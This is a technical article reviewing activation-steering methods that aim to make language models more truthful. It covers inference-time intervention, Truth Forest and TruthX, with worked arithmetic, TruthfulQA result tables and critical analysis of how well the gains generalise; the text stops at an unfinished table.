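Suppose a head's output had only two entries, with an average of (0.5, 0.2) for true answers and (0.1, −0.1) for false ones. The difference is (0.4, 0.3), and dividing it by its length, 0.5, gives θ = (0.8, 0.6). If σ is 0.4 and α is 15, the value Li and colleagues chose, the method adds 15 × 0.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4.8, 3.6) to every output of this head, a shift 12 times as long as the distance between the two averages.

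The shifts used in practice are similarly large. With about as many true examples as false ones, the two averages can be at most about two standard deviations apart, because the gap between them adds to the standard deviation. A shift of 15 standard deviations is therefore at least seven times that gap. When Marks and Tegmark tested mass-mean directions, they moved hidden states by exactly the gap between the averages.

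LLaMA-7B's output barely changed even when Li and colleagues pushed the same number of heads 20 standard deviations in random directions. They argue that changing one head can hardly disturb fluency or knowledge, while coordinated changes to many heads can affect something broader, such as a tendency to tell the truth.

### Storing the shift in the model's weights

The added term ασₕθₕ does not depend on the token or the question. Multiplying out the brackets in the update gives:

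Σₕ Qₕ Attₕ(Pₕx) + α Σₕ σₕQₕθₕ

The first sum is what the unmodified model computes. The second contains only constants, so it can be computed once, before the model runs, and it gives one fixed vector per layer however many heads are involved. Neural networks often add such a constant, called a bias, to a module's output. Setting the attention module's output bias to this vector builds the intervention into the model and adds almost no computation when the model runs.

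Two models with the shift already built in are available to download. *honest_llama2_chat_7B*, by likenneth, is based on LLaMA-2, and *honest_llama_7B*, by jujipotle, applies the shift to the original LLaMA with α = 15 and 48 heads. Because the shift is built in as a bias, it affects every token, including those in the user's question. By contrast, *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) adds the vector only at the last token position.

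Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, worked out how far this trick extends. They replace the linear probe with a quadratic one, which scores a hidden state as xᵀWx + wᵀx + b, where W is a symmetric matrix. The direction that raises this score fastest is 2Wx + w, which varies with the hidden state. A step of size α along it gives:

x + α(2Wx + w) = (I + 2αW)x + αw

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The right-hand side is a matrix times x plus a constant. If a linear layer produced x, both can be folded into that layer's weights and bias, so the shift again adds no computation when the model runs. Zhu and Khalili prove that this works only for probes of degree two or lower. For any other smooth probe, a shift based on the gradient has to be computed while the model runs.

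### Results on the 2023 models

When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, LLaMA-7B, like GPT-3, answered that you get seven years of bad luck. With the intervention, it answered that the pieces will break. The table gives the overall scores on TruthfulQA. The Info column is approximate because it is True*Info divided by True.

| Model and method | True (%) | Info (%) | True*Info (%) | Multiple choice (%) | Cross-entropy | KL |
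|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 | 97 | 30.5 | 25.7 | 2.16 | 0 |
| + supervised fine-tuning | 47.1 | 77 | 36.1 | 24.2 | 2.10 | 0.01 |
| + intervention | 49.1 | 89 | 43.5 | 25.9 | 2.48 | 0.40 |
| + few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 100 | 49.5 | 32.5 | – | – |
| + few-shot prompting and intervention | 53.5 | 96 | 51.4 | 32.5 | – | – |
| Alpaca | 32.7 | 99 | 32.5 | 27.8 | 2.56 | 0 |
| + intervention | 66.6 | 98 | 65.1 | 31.9 | 2.92 | 0.61 |
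| Vicuna | 55.6 | 93 | 51.5 | 33.3 | 2.63 | 0 |
| + intervention | 88.6 | 84 | 74.0 | 38.9 | 3.36 | 1.41 |

In the LLaMA-7B rows, each method uses 5% of the questions, about 40. Supervised fine-tuning retrains all the model's weights on the true and false answers. Few-shot prompting, which puts example questions and answers in the prompt, scored six points higher than the intervention. The two were almost level on truth, and the gap came entirely from few-shot prompting's more informative answers. However, the intervention does not lengthen the prompt, and combining the two gave the best score.

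Li and colleagues used two-fold cross-validation for Alpaca and Vicuna. They used half of the questions to find the heads and directions, tested the intervention on the other half, then swapped the halves. Alpaca's True*Info score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%, surpassing the 53% scored by the unmodified 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which is nine times larger.

The LLaMA-7B results vary from run to run. When half of the questions were used for training, the average True*Info was 42.3%, slightly below the 43.5% in the table, despite much more training data. The standard deviation over five runs was 0.0495, which presumably means about 5 percentage points. Li and colleagues published all the answers from one run, and its True*Info works out at about 51%.

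"Inference-Time Intervention" also used the half-and-half design to compare directions on LLaMA-7B, choosing the best strength for each. Random directions gave a True*Info of 31.2%, compared with 30.5% for the unmodified model, so simply disturbing these heads does not help. Directions from contrast-consistent search gave 33.4%, the probes' own weights gave 34.8%, and the mass-mean directions gave 42.3%. This fits the earlier point that the best vector for classifying can be a poor one for steering.

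Shifting every head instead of only selected ones gave just 35.4%. Li and colleagues also tried selecting single entries of the head outputs by the size of their probe weights, keeping the total number of entries the same. This made 55.3% of answers true, compared with 45.1% for selected whole heads, but True*Info was lower, at 39.2%, because many of the answers were uninformative.

### Truthful or merely cautious?

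As α increases, True*Info rises to a peak and then falls. At first, the model's false answers decline faster than its informative ones. Beyond the peak, the loss of informativeness outweighs the gain in truthfulness. Li and colleagues found that the model also answers more questions with "I have no comment" as α increases.

The phrase "I have no comment" comes from the standard TruthfulQA prompt, which instructs the model to use it unless it is completely certain of the answer. One example in the prompt gives it as the answer to "What is the square root of banana?" It is also the reference answer to some of the benchmark's questions, so the intervention's directions may partly point towards declining to answer.

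The best value of α depends on the user. Li and colleagues suggest a high value for users who are very worried about false answers and a lower one for those who also need helpful answers. They chose α = 15 and K = 48 using 81 questions, 10% of the total. *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression* (2024) instead describes a method that runs the intervention at five strengths, from 5 to 25, and trains a small network on the resulting correct and incorrect responses.

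Li and colleagues limited α partly because the shift also affects the model's predictions on ordinary text. They measured this effect on a sample of web pages using cross-entropy, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. For LLaMA-7B, cross-entropy rose from 2.16 to 2.48. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token fell from 11.5% to 8.4%. For Vicuna, it fell by about half, from 7.2% to 3.5%.

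The other measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the model's predictions with and without the shift, and is zero if they are identical. If the original model gave two possible tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the shifted one gave them 60% and 40%, the divergence would be about 0.10. The measured divergence was 0.40 for LLaMA-7B and 1.41 for Vicuna, so Vicuna's large gain in truthfulness came with a large change in its general behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning scored well on both measures, but its training included text from the same web collection.

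The published answers also cast doubt on what improved. In one category, the question describes a little-known person who shares a first name with a famous one, and the model has to complete the name. The intervention changed the automatic judge's verdict from false to true on 8 of the 23 answers, but none of the eight gives the right name. In two the model declines to answer, in one it says only "Jennifer", and in five it describes the famous person. For a question about the investor Steve Jurvetson, the model answered "Steve Jobs" without the intervention, which the judge marked false. With the intervention, it said accurately that Steve Jobs co-founded Apple and ran NeXT, but it still did not identify Jurvetson.

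The judge also makes plain mistakes, such as accepting an answer that wrongly said the composer Salieri was not a contemporary of Mozart. When Li and colleagues announced the method on a forum, one commenter guessed that the judge had misclassified 10–20% of the answers. The commenter also suspected that much of the gain came from a more careful style, which a good prompt could also produce. Li and colleagues had rated LLaMA-7B's answers themselves without knowing which came from the modified model. They found that the judge slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness, but saw no sign that it favoured their method.

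The multiple-choice scores partly support the reader's suspicion. The model cannot decline or change the subject on this test. Alpaca gained 4 points on it, compared with 33 on True*Info, and LLaMA-7B gained almost nothing with 5% of the questions. If the intervention mainly made the model's stored knowledge easier to use, these scores would probably have risen more.

Still, in the category on superstitions, 8 of 22 answers became true and none became false. In other categories, some true answers became false. For example, LLaMA-7B's answer about smoking changed from saying that doctors advise people to quit to saying that they recommend the least harmful brand.

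### Truth Forest

Li and colleagues noticed that one direction per head does not capture everything about truth. After training a probe on the best head, they trained a second one whose weights had to be at right angles to the first probe's, and it still did better than chance.

Truth Forest, a follow-up method, builds on this observation. It trains a group of probes on each head, with their directions at right angles to one another so that each captures a pattern the others miss. It ranks the groups by how well they separate true from false answers on held-out data, keeps the best K, and combines the directions within each group into one weighted sum. If a head's first two directions were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the combined direction would be (0.8, 0.6, 0). Truth Forest then shifts the model's hidden states along the combined direction, much as the original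 method does.

Truth Forest also changes the training data. Li and colleagues train their probes only on hidden states from the last token of a complete answer, but the intervention acts while the answer is still unfinished. A direction that separates true from false finished answers may not work on hidden states from the middle of a sentence. Truth Forest's Random Peek technique takes hidden states from a wider range of positions in the text, to make the training examples more like the hidden states the model computes as it writes.

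For LLaMA-7B, Truth Forest raised True from 30.6% to 77.2% and True*Info from 29.6% to 63.2%. The original method's True*Info on the same model was between 42.3% and 43.5%. Truth Forest's scores imply that informativeness fell from about 97% to 82%, so it still traded some informativeness for truthfulness.

### The method on newer models

Inference-time intervention has much less effect on more recent models. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) compares it with the paper's own method, A-LQR, on TruthfulQA. The table gives True*Info in per cent.

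| Model | Unmodified | Inference-time intervention | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6 | 47.5 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 | 53.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 | 57.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.3 | 53.2 | 84.7 |

The intervention gained at most 7 points here and made two of the models slightly worse. In *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it also had mixed effects, raising the share of true answers from 45.5% to 50.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct but lowering it from 48.4% to 47.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In both papers the intervention is a baseline that the researchers wanted to beat, but the similar results suggest that the doubling seen with Alpaca was unusual.

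Researchers often argue that one fixed shift cannot suit every question. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) points out that a fixed shift can spoil answers that were already correct, as happened with the advice on smoking. Weng and colleagues choose a different mixture of directions for each question, which raised the share of true answers to 62.4% on the Llama model and 54.3% on the Qwen model. In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sort the true and false head outputs into clusters, pair each false cluster with a true one, and use the direction that best matches the current hidden state. Across six open-weight models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, this improved True*Info by 9.9% on average over the best fixed-direction method and kept the models from collapsing into refusals.

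A-LQR's results complicate this diagnosis, because it pushes along a fixed direction in each layer and varies only the amount. It starts from the mass-mean direction and sets a target for how far along it the hidden state should be. As the model runs, A-LQR pushes in proportion to the hidden state's distance from that target. It also acts on the residual stream at every layer, instead of on a few dozen heads, and accounts for how each push will affect later layers. The comparison does not test these changes separately, so the original method's weakness may lie in its constant strength or its choice of heads as much as in its single direction. A-LQR lowered the two Qwen models' scores on a test of general knowledge by about 7 points.

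## How does TruthX edit a model's representations?

TruthX, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, computes a new vector for every token, whereas inference-time intervention adds the same vector to a head's output whatever the question. A small neural network splits the output of an attention or feed-forward module into two parts, one for truth and one for meaning. TruthX shifts the truth part and translates the change back into the model's hidden-state space.

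On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, TruthX raised True*Info on TruthfulQA from 31.90% to 65.45% and MC1 from 34.64% to 54.22%. Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, and the resulting MC1 scores appear below beside each part.

### Training pairs

Each training example has a question, a true answer and a false answer. The researchers run the model on the question followed by the true answer, then on the question followed by the false one, and save the output of every attention and feed-forward module each time. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 32 layers and 64 of these modules, two per layer, and each outputs a vector of 4,096 numbers per token.

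TruthX trains only on the tokens that occur in both the true and the false answer to a question. For a question about learning during sleep, the true answer is "People cannot learn in their sleep" and the false answer is "People can learn languages in their sleep". The word "sleep" occurs in both, but its hidden states differ because attention has mixed in information from different earlier words. Since the token is the same, the network cannot separate the two answers by vocabulary alone. Training on all the tokens instead lowered MC1 from 54.22% to 41.62%.

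This filter doesn't exclude tokens whose hidden states are identical in both runs. A token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so "People" has the same hidden states in both. Unless the researchers removed such pairs, the training data contain identical vectors with opposite labels, and any classifier must get one of the two wrong.

### Two encoders and a decoder

An auto-encoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The one in TruthX has two encoders and a decoder, and it handles the outputs of all the modules:

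h_truth = TruthEnc(x)

h_sem = SemEnc(x)

x′ = Dec(h_sem + Attn(h_sem, h_truth))

- **x** is a module's output for one token, and **x′** is the rebuilt version.
- **h_truth** is a vector of 1,024 numbers in what the researchers call the truthful space.
- **h_sem** is a vector of the same size in the semantic space, which is meant to hold the token's meaning.
- **Attn** is an attention step that combines the two, with h_sem as the query and h_truth as the key and value.

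Each encoder has two layers, which reduce the 4,096 numbers to 2,048 and then to 1,024. The decoder reverses these steps. The two encoders and the decoder use ReLU units and together have about 31 million weights, less than 0.5% as many as the language model.

The equation leaves the attention step unclear. With only one key, ordinary attention gives that key a weight of 1 whatever the query is. If the step had no learned weights, it would return h_truth, and the decoder would receive the sum of the two vectors. However, replacing the step with plain addition lowered MC1 to 44.19%, so the step must do more than add the vectors. Checking it in the published code would help anyone rebuilding TruthX.

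### What each loss prevents

The first of the three losses, the reconstruction loss, is the mean squared difference between x and x′. It stops the encoders from discarding information the decoder needs to rebuild the module's output.

The second, the contrastive loss, gives the two spaces their separate roles. For a vector s, a set S⁺ of vectors that should be close to it and a set S⁻ of vectors that should be far away, the loss is

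CTR(s, S⁺, S⁻) = −log [ sum over S⁺ of e^(sim(s, s′)/τ) ÷ sum over S⁺ and S⁻ of e^(sim(s, s′)/τ) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, and τ is 0.1. Suppose each set contains one vector. If s has a similarity of 0.8 to the vector in S⁺ and 0.2 to the one in S⁻, the loss is about 0.002. If the similarities are swapped, the loss is about 6.

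In the truthful space, S⁺ contains all vectors with the same true-or-false label as s, and S⁻ contains all those with the opposite label. This pulls the true examples together and pushes them away from the false ones. In the semantic space, S⁺ contains only the same token from the opposite answer, and S⁻ contains different tokens with the same label as s. The two versions of "sleep" should therefore end up close together in the semantic space and far apart in the truthful space. If the semantic vector also encoded truth, it would keep the original truth signal after a later edit to the truthful vector.

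Without the contrastive loss, MC1 was 34.64%, exactly the score of the unmodified model. Removing the semantic space altogether gave 43.70%.

The third loss is the editing loss. For each pair, the researchers swap the two truthful vectors and decode each new combination. The false answer's semantic vector with the true answer's truthful vector should give the true answer's module output, and the other combination should give the false answer's. The loss is the sum of the two mean squared errors. It stops the decoder from ignoring h_truth, which the reconstruction loss alone would allow if h_sem carried all the information. Without the editing loss, MC1 fell to 45.41%.

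The total loss is the unweighted sum of the three losses. Zhang and colleagues minimise it with Adam, a standard training algorithm, at a learning rate of 0.0001.

### From a direction to an edit

After training, the researchers average the truthful vectors of all the true examples and subtract the average for the false ones:

δ = mean(h_truth of true examples) − mean(h_truth of false examples)

This is the mass-mean direction again, but in the truthful space, so it has 1,024 entries and nobody can add it directly to a module's output of 4,096. TruthX converts it by decoding the current token twice, once with δ added and once with δ subtracted, and taking the difference:

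Δ = Dec(h_sem + Attn(h_sem, h_truth + δ)) − Dec(h_sem + Attn(h_sem, h_truth − δ))

The edited output is then

x̂ = x + αΔ

where α is the strength. The model continues with x̂ in place of x. TruthX could have used the decoded vector itself as the new output, but the decoder never rebuilds x perfectly, and its errors would have entered the model at every edited module. Taking a difference cancels any error that the two decoded versions share.

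Although δ is the same for every token, Δ is not. To see why, suppose the decoder were linear, Dec(z) = Wz + b, and the attention step were plain addition. Then

Δ = [W(h_sem + h_truth + δ) + b] − [W(h_sem + h_truth − δ) + b] = 2Wδ

The terms that depend on the token cancel, leaving a fixed vector like the one in inference-time intervention. The variation must therefore come from the nonlinear parts of the network, such as ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. If a unit's input is 2 and δ changes it by 1 in each direction, the outputs are 3 and 1, a difference of 2. For an input of 0 the difference is 1, and for an input of −2 it is 0. With thousands of units, both the size and the direction of Δ can change from token to token.

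*Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless classes TruthX as a fixed method with a universal editing vector. That description fits δ and the choice of modules, which are the same for every question, but not Δ. *TruthFlow* (2025) goes further and trains a model to generate a separate correction vector for each query. Zhang and colleagues' ablations do not test replacing Δ with its average over many tokens, so it is unclear how much TruthX gains from the variation in Δ.

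Because the edit varies, it cannot be stored as a bias in the model's weights, unlike the fixed shift of inference-time intervention. The encoders and decoder have to run at every edited module for each token.

### Ten modules and two strengths

TruthX edits only the modules where the truthful space best separates true from false. For each module, Zhang and colleagues classify the validation examples by whether h_truth has a higher cosine similarity to the average true vector or to the average false one. They rank all 64 modules by accuracy and edit the top 10. The table gives True*Info in per cent for different numbers of edited modules and editing strengths. The unmodified model scores 31.90%.

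| Edited modules | α = −1.0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.11 | 31.29 | 32.40 | 35.66 |
| 5 | 8.57 | 50.45 | 56.81 | 62.72 |
| 10 | 7.71 | 51.70 | 59.47 | 65.45 |

Editing several modules raises the score more than editing one strongly. One module at full strength adds less than 4 points, while five modules at a tenth of that strength add almost 19. The best score is at the edge of the range tested, so these results do not show where the gains would stop.

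For multiple choice, the researchers used a strength of 4.5 instead of 1.0, choosing both values by performance on the validation set. A likely reason for the difference is that in multiple choice the model only assigns probabilities to finished answers, so there is no generated text for a strong edit to make incoherent. The two main scores therefore come from different settings and do not show that one edited model can reach both. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) also used 10 modules and a strength of 4.5 when it compared TruthX with another method on multiple choice.

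### Results on Llama-2-7B-Chat

Zhang and colleagues tested TruthX by two-fold cross-validation, as Li and colleagues did for Alpaca and Vicuna. Each training half had 408 questions with one true and one false answer apiece, and a quarter of these questions were used for validation.

| Method | True (%) | Info (%) | True*Info (%) | MC1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 37.0 | 86.3 | 31.9 | 34.6 |
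| Inference-time intervention | 41.7 | 77.7 | 32.4 | 34.6 |
| Truth Forest | 67.4 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 36.7 |
| TruthX | 73.0 | 89.7 | 65.5 | 54.2 |

The rise in MC1 is more striking, since the two earlier methods barely changed that score. A model cannot raise its MC1 score by declining to answer, so TruthX must do more than make the model cautious.

The paper's comparisons with supervised fine-tuning and contrast-consistent search are less informative. The scores for both methods match those that Li and colleagues reported for the original LLaMA-7B, so they apparently come from an older model. That would explain why fine-tuning has an MC1 of only 24.20%, ten points below the unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat.

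TruthX was not trained on the test questions, but the same people wrote the training and test questions, in the same format and to exploit the same kinds of misconception. Any pattern in the wording of TruthfulQA's answers would help in both halves. On five other multiple-choice test sets, TruthX gained less than 5 points.

TruthX also needed very little data. With 40 questions, 30 for training and 10 for validation, True*Info averaged 63.77% over three runs, compared with an average of 65.78% with all 408. Thirty questions cannot teach a model the facts it needs for hundreds of others, so TruthX must be relying on something that the benchmark's true answers have in common. This could be either a general representation of truth or a tendency to reject the assumption behind a question.

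The size of the truthful space also made little difference. Vectors of 64 numbers gave a True*Info of 63.58%, and vectors of 512 gave 67.33%, slightly better than the main version, which uses 1,024. But with 64 numbers, the model answered "I have no comment" 147 times, compared with 87 times for the main version.

### Does the direction represent truth?

Zhang and colleagues replaced δ with other vectors to test whether its direction matters. Reversing δ lowered MC1 to 15.54%, which is worse than blind guessing. Random directions in the truthful space averaged 35.04%, and random directions at right angles to δ averaged 34.88%, both about the same as the unmodified model. A direction learned in the semantic space gave 34.64%. So the effect depends on the direction of δ, not just on disturbing the model.

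The model's written answers give a better idea of what δ contains. When asked which UFO report was later proved to involve aliens, the unmodified model answered that a few sightings had been proven genuine, including Roswell. With TruthX, it answered that there was no widely accepted scientific evidence of alien involvement. In the example Zhang and colleagues published with their code, the model with the edit reversed listed invented encounters, including one with an alien who spoke to farmers in clicks and whistles.

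Many of the reversed answers read like jokes. In one, fortune cookies came from "a time-traveling dragon in ancient China", and in another, a person who eats watermelon seeds turns into a watermelon. If δ represented only truth, reversing it would presumably produce more of the common misconceptions that TruthfulQA targets. The jokes suggest that δ also represents tone, with playful fiction at one end and cautious, formal prose at the other.

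The positive edit seems to have a similar side effect. Many of the edited model's answers begin with "There is no", which is often the right response to a TruthfulQA question but sometimes leads to new errors. The unmodified model correctly described the idea that crossing a black cat's path brings bad luck as a common myth, but the edited model wrote that there was no widely accepted superstition of this kind. Another question asked what the physics laboratory CERN did in 2012. The unmodified model correctly answered that it discovered the Higgs boson. With the reversed edit, the model also gave this answer but added a party with disco dancing. With the positive edit, it wrote that CERN's collider ran no experiments that year because of repairs.

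### Why does it beat the earlier methods?

Zhang and colleagues give two main reasons. One is that inference-time intervention and Truth Forest act on "attention patterns", while TruthX edits the representations that attention and feed-forward modules produce. But the earlier methods shift the outputs of attention heads, not attention weights, as Liao and colleagues' equation for the standard edit also shows. TruthX differs from them by editing the outputs of whole modules, including feed-forward ones.

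It is unclear whether the feed-forward modules are responsible for the gain. The probe was about equally accurate on attention and feed-forward modules, so both contain the signal. Finding out which kind matters more for the edit would require comparing ten attention modules with ten feed-forward modules, and the ablations do not include that comparison.

They also argue that editing attention often leads to uninformative answers. With inference-time intervention, Llama-2-7B-Chat replied "I have no comment" to 187 of the 817 questions, compared with 144 with Truth Forest and 87 with TruthX. Liao and colleagues count 56 questions to which this kind of reply is the right answer. Results for other models show that TruthX does not always avoid the problem.

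The other main reason is that a separate truthful space protects the model's ability to write, which allows stronger edits. Zhang and colleagues tested this by measuring perplexity, which is low when a language model can predict a text well. Edits in the semantic space produced many answers with very high perplexity, often because they contained repeated or strange tokens. Edits in the truthful space produced far fewer. Both this result and the drop in MC1 when the researchers removed the semantic space support separating the two.

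However, low perplexity does not guarantee good writing, because repetitive text can be very predictable. When asked who said "Let them eat cake", the edited model correctly answered that there is no evidence that Marie Antoinette said it. It then repeated several times that the meaning of the phrase in French was unclear.

### TruthX as a probe

The test that ranks modules can also classify hidden states without changing them. It was most accurate in layers 10 to 20 of 32, reaching about 90% on the validation examples. Editing a single module in this range also improved MC1 the most. The strongest signals for SAPLMA and inference-time intervention came from roughly the same part of the network. The test was less accurate for LLaMA-7B and Alpaca than for models trained more extensively to follow human preferences.

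The 90% is not directly comparable with the 83.3% for Li and colleagues' best attention head, because their probe classified whole answers from the last token, while TruthX classifies individual tokens that the true and false answers share.

The probe works on single tokens, so it can show where an answer goes wrong. In the false answer about learning languages during sleep, the hidden states were furthest towards the false side at the word "languages". In another false answer, which began "Low calorie diets are scientifically proven to keep working", they stayed on the false side for the rest of the sentence. Zhang and colleagues explain that once the model has written "Low calorie", it can only continue with something made up. Both examples were hand-picked and use answers from the benchmark, so they do not show how well the probe would find errors in a model's own writing.

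### Thirteen models

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate editor for each of 13 open-weight models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. The table shows each score in per cent before and after the edit.

| Model | True | Info | True*Info | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 18.7 → 47.6 | 93.2 → 91.8 | 17.4 → 43.7 | 28.3 → 49.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | 15.7 → 49.7 | 97.3 → 94.7 | 15.3 → 47.1 | 31.8 → 42.2 |
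| Llama-2-7B | 24.6 → 79.1 | 86.3 → 64.6 | 21.2 → 51.1 | 31.8 → 49.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 37.0 → 73.0 | 86.3 → 89.7 | 31.9 → 65.5 | 34.6 → 54.2 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 46.6 → 73.4 | 87.4 → 91.6 | 40.8 → 67.2 | 34.8 → 54.6 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 38.1 → 68.5 | 77.7 → 85.6 | 29.6 → 58.6 | 36.1 → 50.7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 42.5 → 73.2 | 66.8 → 49.9 | 28.4 → 36.6 | 32.4 → 52.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 37.8 → 63.9 | 84.7 → 89.5 | 32.0 → 57.2 | 38.7 → 48.2 |
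| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 49.3 → 74.9 | 78.5 → 84.5 | 38.7 → 63.3 | 52.3 → 56.4 |
| Baichuan2-7B-Base | 37.9 → 86.9 | 71.6 → 38.1 | 27.2 → 33.1 | 28.5 → 51.3 |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | 47.9 → 93.4 | 67.0 → 38.8 | 32.0 → 36.2 | 36.5 → 50.4 |
| ChatGLM3-6B-Base | 73.1 → 64.0 | 35.1 → 88.5 | 25.7 → 56.7 | 31.1 → 41.5 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 59.6 → 80.5 | 49.8 → 39.7 | 29.7 → 31.9 | 29.6 → 36.1 |

True*Info rose for every model, by 2 to 34 points and by 21 on average. Mistral-7B-v0.1, the two Baichuan2 models and ChatGLM3-6B each gained less than 10 points. In these four models, the share of true answers rose sharply while the share of informative ones fell to 50% or less. Baichuan2-7B-Chat gave true answers 93% of the time, but presumably most were true because they asserted very little.

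By contrast, ChatGLM3-6B-Base's True*Info more than doubled although its answers became less truthful, because it gave informative answers much more often. An average over these models therefore combines quite different changes in behaviour.

MC1 also improved for every model, by 15 points on average. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which started with by far the highest score, had the smallest gain, 4 points. Liao and colleagues found a similar gain on the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 39.1% to 42.8%.

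### Can one model use another's editor?

Twelve of the 13 models have hidden states with 4,096 entries, so an editor trained on one of them will run on any of the other eleven. Zhang and colleagues tested every combination. The table shows MC1 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which scores 34.64% without an editor.

| Editor trained on | MC1 of Llama-2-7B-Chat (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 54.22 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 47.49 |
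| Llama-2-7B | 45.65 |
| ChatGLM3-6B-Base | 29.38 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 29.25 |
| Alpaca-7B | 25.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 23.87 |
| LLaMA-7B | 22.89 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 18.24 |
| Baichuan2-7B-Base | 13.22 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 9.30 |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | 6.24 |

The only helpful editors from other models came from Llama-2-7B, which is the base model for Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, and from Vicuna-7B-v1.5, which was also built from Llama-2-7B. The same pattern holds for the other families. Using another model's editor improved MC1 in 17 of 18 cases where the two models shared a base model, but in only 1 of 114 cases where they did not, and that gain was 0.6 points.

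Zhang and colleagues conclude that pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text, largely determines the truthful space, and that fine-tuning changes it little. The transfers within model families support this. Someone who fine-tunes Llama-2-7B-Chat could probably reuse that model's editor instead of training a new one.

The failures between families could occur even if the models represent truth in fundamentally similar ways. There is no reason to expect two models that start training from different random weights to use the same entry of a hidden state for the same feature. If they use different entries, an editor trained on Mistral would misinterpret Llama's hidden states even if both models had an equally clear truth direction. To test for a shared structure, researchers would first have to learn a mapping from one model's hidden states to the other's.

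Some scores, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat's 6.24%, are far below the roughly 20% expected from guessing, and misreading alone does not explain this. One possibility is that the foreign editor damages the model so badly that it favours some feature more common in the false options, such as shorter wording.

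## Do truthfulness edits work outside the benchmark they were tuned on?

Inference-time intervention and TruthX both learn their directions from TruthfulQA, where most questions are about popular misconceptions. They usually raise scores on other multiple-choice tests by a few points at best, and inference-time intervention sometimes lowers them sharply. It also made one newer model less truthful when writing its own answers to ordinary factual questions.

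### Multiple-choice tests by the original researchers

Li and colleagues applied the intervention to LLaMA-7B on three other datasets without changing the directions or settings. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which contains real Google queries, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, which tests knowledge in 57 academic subjects. Li and colleagues suggest that the clear gain on MMLU occurred because its format resembles TruthfulQA's.

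The gain on Natural Questions is hard to interpret. The model chose between the correct answer and a false one that GPT-4 had written to sound as plausible as possible. Random guessing would score 50%, so the intervention moved LLaMA-7B from slightly below chance to slightly above it. The true and false answers also came from different sources, so a shift in the probability the model assigns to certain wording could account for some of the change.

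Zhang and colleagues ran both methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, again using edits trained only on TruthfulQA. They also tested on FACTOR, where the model must pick the one factually correct continuation of a passage. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Unmodified | Inference-time intervention | TruthX |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (MC1) | 34.64 | 34.64 | 54.22 |
| Natural Questions | 54.90 | 57.83 | 59.60 |
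| TriviaQA | 66.75 | 65.95 | 66.79 |
| FACTOR, news | 64.67 | 53.28 | 65.83 |
| FACTOR, expert | 64.83 | 51.69 | 65.25 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 56.95 | 43.82 | 57.18 |

TruthX gained 19.6 points on TruthfulQA, 4.7 on Natural Questions and less than 1.2 on every other benchmark. Its gains on FACTOR amount to 12 of the 1,036 news examples and 7 of the 2,994 Wikipedia examples. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that TruthX does not disrupt the model in new domains, but these results are weak evidence that it makes the model more accurate there.

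Inference-time intervention lowered scores on FACTOR by 11 to 13 points. A likely reason is that FACTOR uses ordinary prose instead of questions and answers. The intervention had already made LLaMA-7B worse at predicting text from web pages, and choosing a continuation in FACTOR depends on that kind of prediction.

### Misconceptions and missing facts

When a model repeats a myth, its training text often includes the correction too. For example, the text probably contains both the claim that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in your stomach and articles explaining that they do not. A truthfulness edit can help in such cases by making the model more likely to give the correction than the myth.

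Many factual questions don't contrast a myth with the truth. For example, if a model has to choose between 1874 and 1878 as the year a bridge opened, neither date sounds more like a myth. If the model never learned the date, changing its hidden states cannot supply it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest combining TruthX with external sources of knowledge.

An edit could still help when the model has stored the right date but is more likely to output a wrong one. The gains may be small, though, as they were when Gekhman and colleagues used a probe to choose among a model's answers.

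The direction itself may also be too general. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that steering along the general direction did slight harm, and suggests that this direction may play no part in making the model's output truthful.

### When the model writes its own answers

*TruthFlow* uses a harder test, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes an answer instead of choosing one. The questions come from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HaluEval, a benchmark of 10,000 factual questions. GPT-4 judged the answers. Each table cell gives True, then True*Info, in per cent.

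| Test | Unmodified | Inference-time intervention | TruthFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
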